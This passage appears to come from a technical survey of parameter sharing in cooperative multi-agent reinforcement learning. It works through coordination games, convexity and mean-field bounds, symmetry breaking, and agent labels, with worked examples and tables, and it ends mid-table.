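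Fu and colleagues built a grid game called Bridge that resembles a longer version of the XOR game. Two agents start at opposite corners, and each has to reach the other's starting point by crossing a bridge too narrow for them to pass each other. At every step, each agent receives a penalty proportional to its distance from its goal. The best plan is for one agent to step aside while the other crosses. If each agent's observation describes the map from its own corner, the two start with the same observation, and a shared policy gives both the same chance of entering the bridge. In three training runs, a shared policy scored −0.64 on average, while separate policies scored −0.48, the best possible score. The shared policy lost much less here than in the XOR game, where it loses half the value at stake, presumably because the agents in Bridge had time to recover from a bad start.

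### Averaging policies when the cost is convex

Convexity gives another guarantee, which holds even with ties and limited observations. *Optimal Policies for Convex Symmetric Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Their Mean-Field Limit* (Sanjari and Yüksel, 2019) studies exchangeable teams that try to minimise an expected cost $C$.

Their policies choose actions from a convex set, such as speeds between 0 and 3 metres per second, so the average of two allowed actions is also allowed. To average two policies, take the average of their actions for each observation. A team is convex in policies if averaging two lists of policies never costs more than the average of their costs:

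$$C\big(\alpha\boldsymbol{\pi}+(1-\alpha)\boldsymbol{\pi}'\big)\le\alpha\,C(\boldsymbol{\pi})+(1-\alpha)\,C(\boldsymbol{\pi}')\quad\text{for }0<\alpha<1 .$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $\boldsymbol{\pi}'$ each contain one policy per agent. Now take any list $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$ and average it over all $N!$ reorderings. Every agent has each of the $N$ policies in the same share of the reorderings, so every agent ends up with the same average policy, $\bar\pi=\frac1N\sum_i\pi_i$. Then

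$$C(\bar\pi,\dots,\bar\pi)\le\frac1{N!}\sum_{\sigma}C(\pi_{\sigma(1)},\dots,\pi_{\sigma(N)})=C(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N).$$

The inequality follows from convexity, and the equality holds because reordering the policies of an exchangeable team doesn't change its cost. So for any set of separate policies, some shared policy is at least as good.

Suppose two robots lift a shelf that needs a total force of 4. If they apply forces $u_1$ and $u_2$, the cost is $(u_1+u_2-4)^2+u_1^2+u_2^2$, which penalises both a wrong total and the effort of each robot. Forces of 3 and 1 give a cost of $0+9+1=10$. If both robots apply the average force of 2, the total is still right and the cost falls to $0+4+4=8$.

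Convexity is easy to check when no agent's action affects what another agent observes. Sanjari and Yüksel proved in their earlier paper that it is then enough for the cost to be convex in the actions, provided that reordering the actions doesn't change the cost and the observations are exchangeable. The 2019 paper extends the result to teams that act over several steps, where one agent's actions can change another's observations. A convex cost may then not be enough. In a well-known counterexample by the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen, which the paper cites, the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, but the problem is not convex in policies. Convexity can fail when an agent's observation depends on an earlier action but the agent doesn't have the information that action was based on. If each agent has the information behind every action that affects its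 observations, linear problems of this kind are convex.

The XOR game violates the convexity condition. Its actions are discrete, so the quantities to average are probabilities. If the agents play 0 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected payoff is

$$J(p,q)=p(1-q)+(1-p)q=p+q-2pq .$$

The lists $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each give $J = 1$, but their average, $(0.5,0.5)$, gives only $J = 0.5$. If the loss is defined as $1-J$, averaging raises it from 0 to 0.5.

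Other one-step games with discrete actions have the same difficulty. The expected payoff is linear in each agent's own probabilities, so all the curvature comes from products of different agents' probabilities, such as $-2pq$, which curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The convexity condition therefore holds only if there are no such products, which means that the payoff is a sum of separate contributions and the agents don't interact. So the condition is mainly useful for continuous actions such as forces, speeds or power levels.

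A game can violate the condition without any loss from sharing. If the XOR game paid 1 for equal actions, the payoff would be $1-p-q+2pq$, which also violates the condition. But two copies of a policy that always plays 0 would earn 1, the most any pair of policies could earn.

### Games in which sharing loses almost everything

The loss in the XOR game is a factor of two, but with more agents it can grow exponentially. In a game that Chen and colleagues attribute to Kuba and colleagues (2021), an even number $N$ of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if agents $1$ to $N/2$ choose 0 and the rest choose 1, and nothing otherwise. Separate policies earn 1. If a shared policy plays 0 with probability $\theta$, it earns

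$$\theta^{N/2}(1-\theta)^{N/2}=\big(\theta(1-\theta)\big)^{N/2}\le\left(\tfrac14\right)^{N/2}=2^{-N}.$$

Chen and colleagues give the best shared value as $2^{1-N}$, which is twice $2^{-N}$. Their figure applies to a slightly different version in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023), where the team also earns 1 if the first half choose 1 and the second half choose 0. With two winning joint actions instead of one, the best shared policy earns $2\times2^{-N}=2^{1-N}$, or about two in a million for twenty agents.

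For $N\ge4$, the agents in these games are not interchangeable, although the games are often cited as a warning about parameter sharing. With four agents, the actions 0, 0, 1, 1 give a reward of 1, while the same actions reordered as 0, 1, 0, 1 give 0. The reward depends on which agents choose 0, and a shared policy without agent labels can't treat agents 2 and 3 differently. The game violates the condition on rewards in Chen and colleagues' theorem. They exclude it for a different reason, saying that its agents act on the raw state and so violate the condition on observations, but every observation function meets that condition when there is only one state.

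If the team earned 1 whenever exactly half the agents chose 0, regardless of which half, the reward would be symmetric. A shared policy that has each agent toss a fair coin would then succeed with probability $\binom{N}{N/2}/2^N$, or about 18% for twenty agents. The loss is large but grows slowly with the number of agents.

Even so, symmetric agents can suffer an exponential loss. Fu and colleagues define a permutation game in which $N$ agents each choose one of $N$ actions, and the team earns 1 only if no two agents choose the same one. This is like sending twenty robots to twenty packing stations, one each, without letting them communicate. If the shared policy chooses action $k$ with probability $p_k$, the team succeeds with probability

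$$N!\;p_1p_2\cdots p_N\le\frac{N!}{N^N},$$

because the product is largest when all the probabilities are equal. The table gives the best shared value in all four games. Separate policies earn 1 in each.

| Agents | One winning joint action | Two winning joint actions | Any even split wins | Permutation game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
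| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0020 | 0.25 | 0.00036 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.0000019 | 0.18 | 0.000000023 |

With two agents, the last three columns all describe the XOR game. The permutation game has the largest loss for ten or more agents, even though reordering the agents never changes its reward. The loss is large because all the agents are tied, they act only once, and a single clash eliminates the whole reward. If the robots could observe one another's positions, each could go to a different station.

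### Why retraining one agent cannot help

Emmons and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game with a team reward, any locally optimal shared policy is a Nash equilibrium. A shared policy is locally optimal if no small change, made by all agents together, can improve it. Retraining one agent while the others keep such a policy can't raise the team's return, however much that agent's policy changes.

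The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. Suppose one agent could raise the team's return by $\Delta>0$ by switching to action $a$ while the others kept the shared policy. Now let all $N$ agents switch to $a$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$, independently of one another. The probability that exactly one agent switches is about $N\varepsilon$, and the team then gains $\Delta$ on average. The probability that two or more switch is about $\tfrac12N(N-1)\varepsilon^2$, and the result may then be very bad. The team's return changes by

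$$N\varepsilon\Delta+\text{terms of order }\varepsilon^2 .$$

For small enough $\varepsilon$, the first term is larger, so the return rises. A small change made by all agents therefore improves the shared policy, contradicting the assumption that it was a local optimum.

Suppose a switch by exactly one of twenty robots gains 0.1, while two or more switches at once lose 10. If each robot switches with probability 0.01, the expected change is a loss of about 0.15. If the probability is 0.0005, exactly one robot switches about 1% of the time and two or more switch about 0.005% of the time, so the expected change is a gain of about 0.0005.

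In the XOR game, the best shared policy is to toss a fair coin. As with the coin-tossing taxis, retraining agent 1 alone can't raise the team's payoff above 0.5, so one might wrongly conclude that no better solution exists. If the two agents instead play 0 with probabilities $0.5+\varepsilon$ and $0.5-\varepsilon$, the team earns $0.5+2\varepsilon^2$, which reaches 1 at $\varepsilon=0.5$. Retraining the agents in turn can also work, because agent 1 may by chance end up playing 0 more often than 1. Agent 2 then does better by always playing 1.

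The theorem requires all agents to receive the same reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, where they don't, the shared policy with the highest average payoff is to cooperate, but a single player who defects raises its own payoff from 3 to 5. The result still holds approximately when the agents' rewards differ slightly. If each agent's payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of a common payoff, no agent can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from a local optimum of the common payoff.

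The proof also requires that a policy can move a tiny amount of probability to any action. Robots that choose their speed from a Gaussian distribution can't do this. If the distribution is narrow and centred on 1 metre per second, a small change can raise the mean to 1.01, but it can't make the robot drive at 3 metres per second one time in two hundred. Training can therefore stop at a shared policy even though a single agent could improve the result by changing its own behaviour a lot. In tasks with many steps, an "action" in the proof is a plan for the whole episode, and an agent must be able to adopt such a plan with a small probability. Emmons and colleagues note that ordinary policies, which randomise separately at each step, may be unable to reproduce this mixture of plans if the agents forget earlier observations. It is also hard to check whether a trained network is at a local optimum.

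The theorem also covers partial sharing. In the earlier example with four robots and two radio channels, the team earns 2 points if all four share a policy and 4 if each robot shares one only with the robot opposite it. Both solutions are Nash equilibria, so checking whether any single robot can improve on the first won't show that the second exists.

### Which shared optima survive joint changes

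Even when no single agent can improve on a shared optimum by changing its own policy, several agents may be able to do so by making small changes at once. Emmons and colleagues show that in a non-degenerate game with a team reward, a locally optimal shared policy is also a local optimum among separate policies if and only if it is deterministic.

Suppose all agents follow a deterministic policy and each deviates with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Deviations by one agent alone lower the return by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. Deviations by several agents together may raise it, but only by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ or less, so the total effect is negative. If the policy is random, each agent is indifferent between the actions it mixes, since otherwise it would use only the better ones. Deviations by one agent among these actions therefore do not change the return,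 and the total effect depends on joint deviations. In the XOR game, joint deviations raise the return by $2\varepsilon^2$.

"Non-degenerate" excludes games in which indifference between actions invalidates this comparison. A deterministic equilibrium is degenerate if two or more agents could each switch to another action alone without lowering the team's reward. Suppose two agents choose among actions $a$, $b$ and $c$. The team earns 1 if either plays $a$, slightly more than 1 if one plays $b$ and the other $c$, and −10 if both play $b$ or both play $c$. The best shared policy is always to play $a$. But if one agent sometimes plays $b$ and the other sometimes plays $c$, the team does slightly better, and neither agent lowers the reward by deviating alone. A random equilibrium is degenerate if it never matters which of the mixed actions the agents choose.

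A randomized shared optimum stays stable during ordinary shared training because all the copies change together. It can fail when agents start to learn separately or their rewards begin to differ. Suppose each agent in the XOR game gets a tiny bonus for playing 0. Each agent now prefers 0 as long as the other tosses a coin. If both switch at once, they always play 0 and the team's payoff falls from 0.5 to zero. Emmons and colleagues measured this effect in random games with unstable optima. They changed the agents' payoffs by an arbitrarily small amount in the most harmful way and let all agents respond simultaneously. The average loss ranged from 56% to 90% of the expected payoff, depending on the numbers of players and actions.

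One experiment measured how often the best shared policy is random, using symmetric games with two to five players and two to five actions, 100 games for each combination. The payoff depended only on how many players chose each action, and was drawn uniformly between −100 and 100 for each possible set of counts. Two algorithms searched for the best shared policy, each running ten times per game, and the best result was kept. The optimum was random, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on the number of players and actions.

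This percentage differs from the share of games in which separate policies would do better. Sharing loses nothing only if every player chooses the same action in the combination with the highest payoff, and the chance of that is the fraction of combinations in which all players choose the same action. With two players and two actions, that is two of the three combinations, so sharing loses something in a third of such games. With five players and five actions, it is only 5 of 126.

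| Players | Actions | Unstable shared optimum (measured) | Sharing loses something (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 36% | 33% |
| 3 | 3 | 49% | 70% |
| 4 | 4 | 46% | 89% |
| 5 | 5 | 47% | 96% |

In the smallest games, the two percentages should be equal, and the difference between 36% and 33% is well within the sampling error for a sample of 100. In larger games, many shared optima are stable even though separate policies could earn more.

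Payoffs drawn at random are probably a poor model of most real tasks. Emmons and colleagues also tested coordination games, in which the highest payoffs always go to players who all choose the same action. None of these games had an unstable optimum, but finding the best shared policy was still difficult. Across both kinds of game, a single run found the best known solution between 24% and 93% of the time, depending on the type and size of the game. The best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time, so restarting from different points helped considerably.

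The paper's example with ten robots shows how a shared policy can be stable and still fall short. Each robot chooses action $a$, $b$ or $c$. The team earns 1 if all ten choose $a$, and $1+\varepsilon$ if exactly one chooses $b$ and the other nine choose $c$. Every other combination earns nothing. Separate policies can get $1+\varepsilon$ every time by giving one robot the job of choosing $b$. If the robots share a policy that chooses $b$ with probability $q$ and $c$ otherwise, exactly one robot chooses $b$ with probability

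$$10\,q(1-q)^9,$$

which is highest at $q=0.1$, where it equals $0.9^9\approx0.39$. Trying for the better outcome therefore succeeds at most 39% of the time, and for small $\varepsilon$ the robots do better by always choosing $a$.

Always choosing $a$ remains the best shared policy until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 1.58. At $\varepsilon=1$, for instance, separate policies earn 2 and the shared policy earns 1, so sharing loses half the possible return, as in the XOR game. But here the shared policy is deterministic, and small changes by any group of robots lower the return. All ten robots have to change their actions at the same time to reach the better outcome.

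## Large populations and the cost of sharing

In several of the games above, larger teams lost more reward by sharing a policy, and with twenty agents the best shared policy could earn almost nothing. But in mean-field theory, which studies populations so large that no single member matters, this loss vanishes as the population grows. The two results are compatible because they assume different kinds of reward.

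### Three rewards for the same coin tosses

Suppose an even number $N$ of identical robots wait in the same place, and each must go to a left or a right site. They can't communicate, and their shared policy has no labels, so each robot tosses a fair coin. Let $L$ be the number that go left. The owner could reward the result in three ways:

1. The team earns 1 if robots $1$ to $N/2$ go left and the rest go right. This is the earlier game with one winning joint action, and the team succeeds with probability $2^{-N}$.
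2. The team earns 1 if exactly half the robots go left, whichever they are. As before, the chance of this is $\binom{N}{N/2}/2^N$.
3. The team earns $1-2\,|L/N-\tfrac12|$. An even split earns 1, a 60–40 split earns 0.8, and sending everyone to one site earns nothing.

Separate policies earn 1 in all three cases, and the fair coin is the best shared policy in all three. For the third reward, the average distance of $L$ from $N/2$ is $\frac N2\binom{N}{N/2}/2^N$, so the expected reward is

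$$1-\frac{1}{2^N}\binom{N}{N/2}\approx 1-\frac{0.80}{\sqrt N}.$$

The loss under the third reward therefore equals the chance of success under the second.

| Robots | Named half goes left | Any exact even split | Reward falls with distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.246 | 0.754 |
| 100 | $8\times10^{-31}$ | 0.080 | 0.920 |
| 1,000 | $9\times10^{-302}$ | 0.025 | 0.975 |

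When each robot tosses a coin to choose a direction, the number going left among 100 robots typically differs from 50 by about 5. Among 1,000 robots, it typically differs from 500 by about 16. The error grows in number of robots but falls from 5% to 1.6% of the total. Coin tossing therefore loses almost all of the second reward, which depends on an exact split, but almost none of the third, which only requires the share going left to be close to half.

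How fast the loss shrinks depends on the shape of the reward near its peak. If the team earns $1-4(L/N-\tfrac12)^2$, which is flat at the top, the expected loss is $1/N$, or 0.01 for 100 robots. Even a reward with a sudden jump can do little harm if the jump is far enough from the target. If the team earns 1 whenever between 40% and 60% of the robots go left, and each robot flips a fair coin, the team earns 0.66 on average with 10 robots and 0.96 with 100.

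### Replacing the other agents with a distribution

Mean-field control applies this idea to tasks with many steps. Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, describe it for agents with finitely many states and actions. The method has five steps:

1. Describe the population by the share of agents in each state, $\mu$, and the share taking each action, $\nu$. Twenty robots in two halls have about a million possible arrangements but only 21 possible headcounts.
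2. Let the number of agents go to infinity. The agents' individual luck then averages out, and the current distribution and the policy together determine the next distribution.
3. Follow one representative agent. In state $x$, it takes action $u$ with probability $\pi(u\mid x,\mu)$. Its reward and its next state depend on $x$, $u$, $\mu$ and $\nu$, but not on any other agent by name.
4. Find the policy that maximises the representative agent's expected return, given that the whole population follows the same policy.
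5. Give that policy to all $N$ real agents. Each applies it to its own state and the current distribution.

In the third step, the distribution changes according to

$$\mu_{t+1}(x')=\sum_{x}\sum_{u}\mu_t(x)\,\pi(u\mid x,\mu_t)\,P(x'\mid x,u,\mu_t,\nu_t).$$

Suppose 70% of the robots are in the north hall and the orders are split evenly between north and south. If each northern robot moves south with probability $2/7$ and the southern robots stay put, an infinite fleet ends up with exactly half in each hall. In a fleet of 20, 14 robots make this random choice, so the number that move averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1.7. The northern share is typically off by about 8.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.85 points in a fleet of 2,000.

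The fourth step separates mean-field control from mean-field games. In a mean-field game, the representative agent maximises its own return while the population's behaviour stays fixed, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. Mean-field control also counts the effect of a policy change on everyone else. The pooled update with individual rewards leaves out this effect.

The resulting problem has a single decision-maker, but its state is a distribution and its action is a rule that assigns action probabilities to every state. Gu and colleagues solve it with a version of $Q$-learning that stores values on a grid of pairs of distributions and rules. The number of samples it needs doesn't depend on $N$, but it depends heavily on one agent's number of states, $|\mathcal X|$, and actions, $|\mathcal U|$, because a grid with spacing $\varepsilon$ has on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^{|\mathcal X||\mathcal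 U|-1}$ points. With a spacing of 0.1, that is about a thousand points for two states and two actions, and about $10^{49}$ for ten states and five actions. In a test on network traffic congestion, the method beat existing multi-agent algorithms once there were more than 50 agents.

The second step assumes that the randomness affecting each agent is independent. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) also covers common noise, which is randomness that affects all agents at once. One of its examples is a network of computers, each either defended or undefended and either infected or not. For each of these four states, a planner chooses the probability that a computer switches its protection on or off. If a wave of attacks reaches every computer at the same time, the infected share stays unpredictable even in an infinite network. The planner can still use one policy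 for all the computers, but the policy has to respond to the distribution of computers across the four states as it changes, because nobody can calculate that distribution in advance.

### Where the square root comes from

Let $J_N(\pi)$ be the average return when $N$ agents all follow $\pi$, and $J_\infty(\pi)$ the return in the infinite population. Gu and colleagues prove that

$$|J_N(\pi)-J_\infty(\pi)|\le\frac{C}{\sqrt N},$$

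with the same constant $C$ for every policy they allow. The agents must be interchangeable and may affect one another only through $\mu$ and $\nu$. Rewards must be bounded. Rewards, transition probabilities and policies must also be Lipschitz in the distribution, meaning that a small change in the distribution changes them by at most a fixed multiple of its size. The third reward for the two sites meets this condition. The second doesn't, since moving one robot in a thousand can change the payment from 1 to 0.

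The square root comes from ordinary sampling error. Given the current states, the agents choose independently, and the share of $N$ independent agents that take an action has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt N)$. This happens at every step, and earlier errors carry over, because agents that respond to a slightly wrong distribution produce another wrong one. If $\delta_t$ is the average error in the distribution after $t$ steps, the proof gives

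$$\delta_{t+1}\le S\,\delta_t+\frac{c}{\sqrt N},\qquad S=(1+2L_P)(1+L_\Pi).$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $L_P$ and $L_\Pi$ measure how strongly transitions and policies respond to the distribution. Since $S$ is at least 1, the bound on the error can grow exponentially with time. The theorem therefore requires $\gamma S<1$, because the discounted sum would otherwise be infinite.

This restriction is severe, because with $\gamma=0.99$, $S$ must be below about 1.01, so $L_P$ can be at most about 0.005 even if the policy ignores the distribution. Agents could barely influence one another's movements. Over a fixed number of steps the sum is always finite, so the $1/\sqrt N$ rate holds without the restriction, but the constant may be very large. The bound also assumes the worst case, in which every deviation compounds. A fleet whose robots tend to leave crowded halls would correct many of these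 deviations.

In *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)* (2022), Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues reported a mistake in an early version of Gu and colleagues' result, which the final version corrects. They also proved the same rate by a different argument, with smaller constants.

The bound makes the mean-field policy nearly as good as any other shared policy. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the infinite population and $\pi_N$ the best shared policy for $N$ agents. Applying the bound once to each gives

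$$J_N(\pi^*)\ge J_\infty(\pi^*)-\frac{C}{\sqrt N}\ge J_\infty(\pi_N)-\frac{C}{\sqrt N}\ge J_N(\pi_N)-\frac{2C}{\sqrt N}.$$

But every term in this chain assumes that all agents use the same policy, so the chain can't rule out that separate policies would do much better.

### Shared and separate policies without convexity

*Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing* (Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel, 2024) makes the missing comparison without assuming that all agents use one policy or needing the convexity condition from the previous section. It assumes that the sets of states and actions are closed and bounded, and that costs and movements depend continuously on an agent's state, its action and the distribution of states.

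Among all possible policies for a finite team, including those of a central controller with full information, some optimal policy is exchangeable, but it need not give every agent the same independent rule. The proof starts with any optimal policy and assigns the agents to its roles at random. This leaves the expected cost unchanged because the agents are interchangeable.

Their counterexample to a stronger result is the XOR game spread over two steps. Two agents start in state 1, and each chooses state 0 or 1 for the next step. At each step, the team receives a penalty for any departure from an even split. The starting position adds a penalty of 0.5 under any policy. Separate policies can then split the agents evenly and avoid any further penalty, for a total of 0.5. A shared policy can do no better than choosing each state with equal probability, which adds 0.25 on average, for a total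 of 0.75.

Shuffling the roles in this example requires common randomness, a random draw that affects both agents. One coin toss decides whether agent 1 gets state 0 and agent 2 gets state 1, or the reverse. The two assignments are equally likely, so the arrangement is exchangeable, and the split is always even. However, the agents' choices are perfectly correlated. Letting both agents observe the same coin would not guarantee an even split, because after either outcome, two agents with identical policies and no labels would still face the XOR game and would split at most half the time.

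In an infinite population, this advantage of assigned roles disappears. De Finetti's theorem states that any infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent, identically distributed ones. Exchangeable behaviour among infinitely many agents can therefore always be produced by drawing one common random number and then letting every agent act independently with the same policy, which may depend on that number. Sanjari and colleagues show that the best finite-team policies approach this form as $N$ grows, at least along a subsequence of team sizes. They then prove that the common number is unnecessary. Intuitively, the expected reward of a policy that depends on the number is an average over its possible values, so the agents can do at least as well by always acting on the best value.

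In the two-site example, if a random shuffle sends exactly half of the $N$ robots left, the choices of any two robots have a correlation of $-1/(N-1)$. That is $-1$ for two robots, $-0.11$ for ten and $-0.01$ for a hundred. This negative correlation makes the split exact, and it is the lowest possible for $N$ exchangeable quantities. In an infinite population the correlation can't be negative, but the law of large numbers produces an even split without negative correlation.

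Sanjari and colleagues therefore conclude that one policy, applied by every agent independently, is optimal in the infinite population. Each agent needs only its own state and the distribution of states, and a central controller that tracks every agent can't do better. For a finite team of $N$ agents, the same policy comes within $\varepsilon_N$ of the best any central controller could achieve, and $\varepsilon_N$ goes to zero as $N$ grows.

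Sanjari and colleagues don't prove how fast the error shrinks as $N$ grows. Their argument splits it into two parts, one of which typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ if costs and movements are Lipschitz. They leave the other part, which measures how far an optimal finite team is from independent behaviour, to future work. Gu and colleagues do give a rate, but they compare only shared policies, whereas Sanjari and colleagues include separate ones. No guarantee that covers all Lipschitz rewards can shrink faster than $1/\sqrt N$, because the two-site example has a Lipschitz reward and sharing loses about $0.80/\sqrt N$ there.

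The agents in these results know the current distribution, which a robot with short-range sensors would have to get from another source. A companion paper by Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2024), *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time, their Mean-Field Limits*, removes this requirement. Each agent observes only its own past states, and time is continuous. As before, without convexity, a finite team has an exchangeable optimum that may need different roles, and an infinite population has an optimum in which all agents use one policy and randomise privately. For large finite teams, that policy is nearly optimal among policies that use only private information.

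The companion paper also explains why a proof about Nash equilibria would not have been enough. In an infinite team, a change by one agent usually doesn't affect the average cost. When no agent can improve the result alone, the team is at a Nash equilibrium, however badly it performs.

### Populations with several classes

Many real fleets contain more than one kind of agent. Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues divide the population into $K$ classes, such as vans and motorcycles in a delivery service. Agents in the same class are interchangeable and share a policy, but rewards, movements and policies may differ between classes. The mean-field model follows one representative agent per class.

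If class $k$ has $N_k$ members and the whole population has $N$, the error is at most of order

$$\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^K\sqrt{N_k},$$

which is $\sqrt{K/N}$ for classes of equal size. This applies when agents respond to each class in proportion to its share of the population. If they respond instead to the distribution within each class, the bound becomes

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\frac1{\sqrt{N_k}}.$$

The table compares the two for 1,000 agents in equal classes, leaving out the constants.

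| Classes | Agents per class | Response to share of population | Response to each class's own distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.32 | 32 |

When classes differ in size, a few agents can account for the difference between the two bounds. Suppose a fleet has 990 carriers and 10 charging trucks. The first bound is 0.035, only slightly higher than for a single class. The second is 0.35, nearly all of it from the trucks. If every carrier's battery depends on the fraction of trucks that are free, random variation in one truck's availability affects the whole fleet, and ten trucks are too few for such variation to average out.

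Mondal and colleagues conclude that mean-field control may be a poor approximation when a population is too varied. In the extreme case where every agent is its own class, the first bound stays at order 1 regardless of the number of agents. Carmona and Laurière describe mean-field learning models without homogeneous agents as still rare in 2026. Existing ones include models with a few sub-populations, typically two, and models with one major agent and many minor ones.

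### Neighbours and small teams

A robot in a crowded aisle responds to the few robots around it, not to the average of the fleet. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*, model such cases with a weight $W(i,j)$ for the influence of agent $j$ on agent $i$, so that agent $i$ responds to its own weighted distribution $\mu^i$. The weights in each row and each column add up to 1, so every agent receives and exerts the same total influence. They report that the $1/\sqrt N$ bound still holds if the reward is affine in the distribution, meaning it is a weighted sum of the shares plus a term for the agent's own state and action.

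The reason is easiest to follow for the reward at a single step. Because each column of weights adds up to 1, averaging the agents' local distributions gives the distribution of the whole population:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mu^i=\mu .$$

An affine reward averages in the same way, so the team's average reward doesn't depend on which agents are next to each other. Local crowding would matter if the reward included a penalty that starts only when an aisle is more than half full, because such a penalty is not affine.

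Their conditions only require the transition probabilities to be Lipschitz, which seems too weak when agents have few neighbours. Suppose half the robots are in the north hall, and each robot responds to one other robot. Its probability of being in the north at the next step is $0.1\times|2z-1|$, where $z$ is the share of its neighbours that are in the north now. With one neighbour, $z$ is always 0 or 1, so about 10% of the robots end up in the north. The mean-field model uses $z=\tfrac12$ for everyone and predicts that none do. Adding robots doesn't reduce this error, but giving each robot many neighbours drawn evenly from both halls would. Another approach represents the pattern of connections by a continuous function called a graphon. This keeps the local differences, but the distribution then has infinitely many dimensions, so a program has to divide the agents into a finite number of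 groups to compute anything.

The theory offers little for small teams, even when all its conditions hold. In the two-site example, sharing loses 50% of the reward with two robots and 25% with ten, and the loss falls below 1% only with about 6,400 robots. Most of the StarCraft teams in the experiments described earlier had ten units or fewer, so population size can't explain why sharing worked well for them. Carmona and Laurière recommend mean-field methods for very large populations of exchangeable agents that interact through aggregate quantities. They recommend ordinary multi-agent methods for small or varied teams and for strong interactions between pairs.

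A large team can also have the problems of a small one if the number of roles grows with it. The constant in Gu and colleagues' bound increases with $\sqrt{|\mathcal X|}+\sqrt{|\mathcal U|}$, so if there are as many actions as agents, the bound no longer shrinks. The game with one packing station per robot shows that this is a real loss. Suppose the team no longer needs a perfect assignment and earns the fraction of stations that have at least one robot. The best shared policy without labels picks a station at random, and the expected reward is

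$$1-\left(1-\frac1N\right)^N.$$

This is 0.64 for twenty robots and falls towards $1-1/e\approx0.63$ as the fleet grows. Separate policies fill every station, so sharing loses more than a third of the reward in any fleet of more than a handful of robots.

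## How copies of one policy can take different roles

If twenty robots share a policy without labels and each has to pick a packing station independently, more than a third of the stations stay empty, because nothing distinguishes one robot from another. The copies can divide up the work only if their inputs or memories differ. A designer can create this difference by giving each robot a label or a random number, or by having the robots choose one after another. The difference can also arise by chance, if the robots happen to act differently and then remember what they did.

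### Why identical machines stay identical

In 1980 Dana Angluin asked whether a network of processors that run the same program and have no names can elect a leader, meaning that exactly one processor ends up in a special state. Itai and Rodeh summarise her argument for a ring of four deterministic processors in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*. Processors on opposite sides of the ring are always in the same state. If one becomes leader, the one opposite does too, so either the ring gets two leaders or the program never finishes.

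The lecture notes *Leader Election* prove by induction that if all processors in a ring start in the same state and work in step, they stay in the same state as each other. In each round they send the same messages, receive the same messages and do the same computation, so they also end the round in the same state. According to the notes, the result also holds when every processor is linked to every other.

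That last point depends on how the processors communicate. Kranakis (1996), in *Symmetry and Computability in Anonymous Networks*, reports that in Angluin's own model a fully connected network can single out one processor, but a ring of four can't. Robots that all observe and act at the same time steps are closer to the model in the lecture notes.

By induction, two copies of a deterministic policy always take the same actions if they start with the same memory and keep receiving the same observations. A larger network or longer training can't change this, because the proof applies to any deterministic program. The proof doesn't cover policies that sample their actions at random, but many programs sample only during training and then use the most probable action. In the one-shot XOR game, where two agents earn 1 for choosing different actions, switching from sampling to the most probable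 action lowers the average score of two copies of one policy from 0.5 to zero.

### Agent labels

The most common remedy is to add an agent label to each observation. Terry and colleagues prove that a shared policy with labels can reproduce any set of separate policies. They begin with agents whose sets of possible observations have no element in common, so that every observation $\omega$ reveals which agent received it. Call that agent $i(\omega)$. Given any separate policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$, define a single policy by

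$$\pi(a\mid\omega)=\pi_{i(\omega)}(a\mid\omega),$$

with probability zero for any action the agent doesn't have. Every agent that runs $\pi$ then behaves exactly as it would with its own policy.

If two agents can receive the same observation, the designer attaches each agent's number, so that $\omega$ becomes $(\omega,i)$. The sets of observations no longer overlap, nothing else about the environment has changed, and the construction gives

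$$\pi(a\mid\omega,i)=\pi_i(a\mid\omega).$$

If the separate policies are optimal, the shared policy is too. In the XOR game, for example, the shared policy can be "play 0 if your label is 1, and play 1 if your label is 2".

Terry and colleagues describe this as a proof that labels allow convergence to optimal policies. But the proof only shows that an optimal shared policy exists, and training may not find it. Suppose the labels in the XOR game are $+1$ and $-1$, and the policy has one weight $w$. The first robot plays 0 with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$ and the second with probability $1-p$. Their expected payoff is

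$$p^2+(1-p)^2,$$

which approaches 1 as $w$ becomes very large or very negative. At $w=0$ both robots toss fair coins, the payoff is 0.5 and the gradient is exactly zero. At $w=0.1$ the gradient with respect to $w$ is about 0.025, compared with a maximum of 0.19. Networks start with random weights, so they rarely start exactly at the flat point, but a policy that initially almost ignores its label learns to use it slowly.

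### What labels achieve in experiments

In the Bridge game, adding labels raised the shared policy's score to the best possible, which separate policies also reached. Fu and colleagues also report StarCraft win rates for a shared policy without labels. These results help separate the effect of the label from the effect of pooling experience, because the shared policies in the earlier comparison with separate ones all had labels. The table shows six of the ten maps.

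| Own units against enemy units | Shared, with labels | Shared, no labels | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 89.1% | 35.3% | 44.4% |
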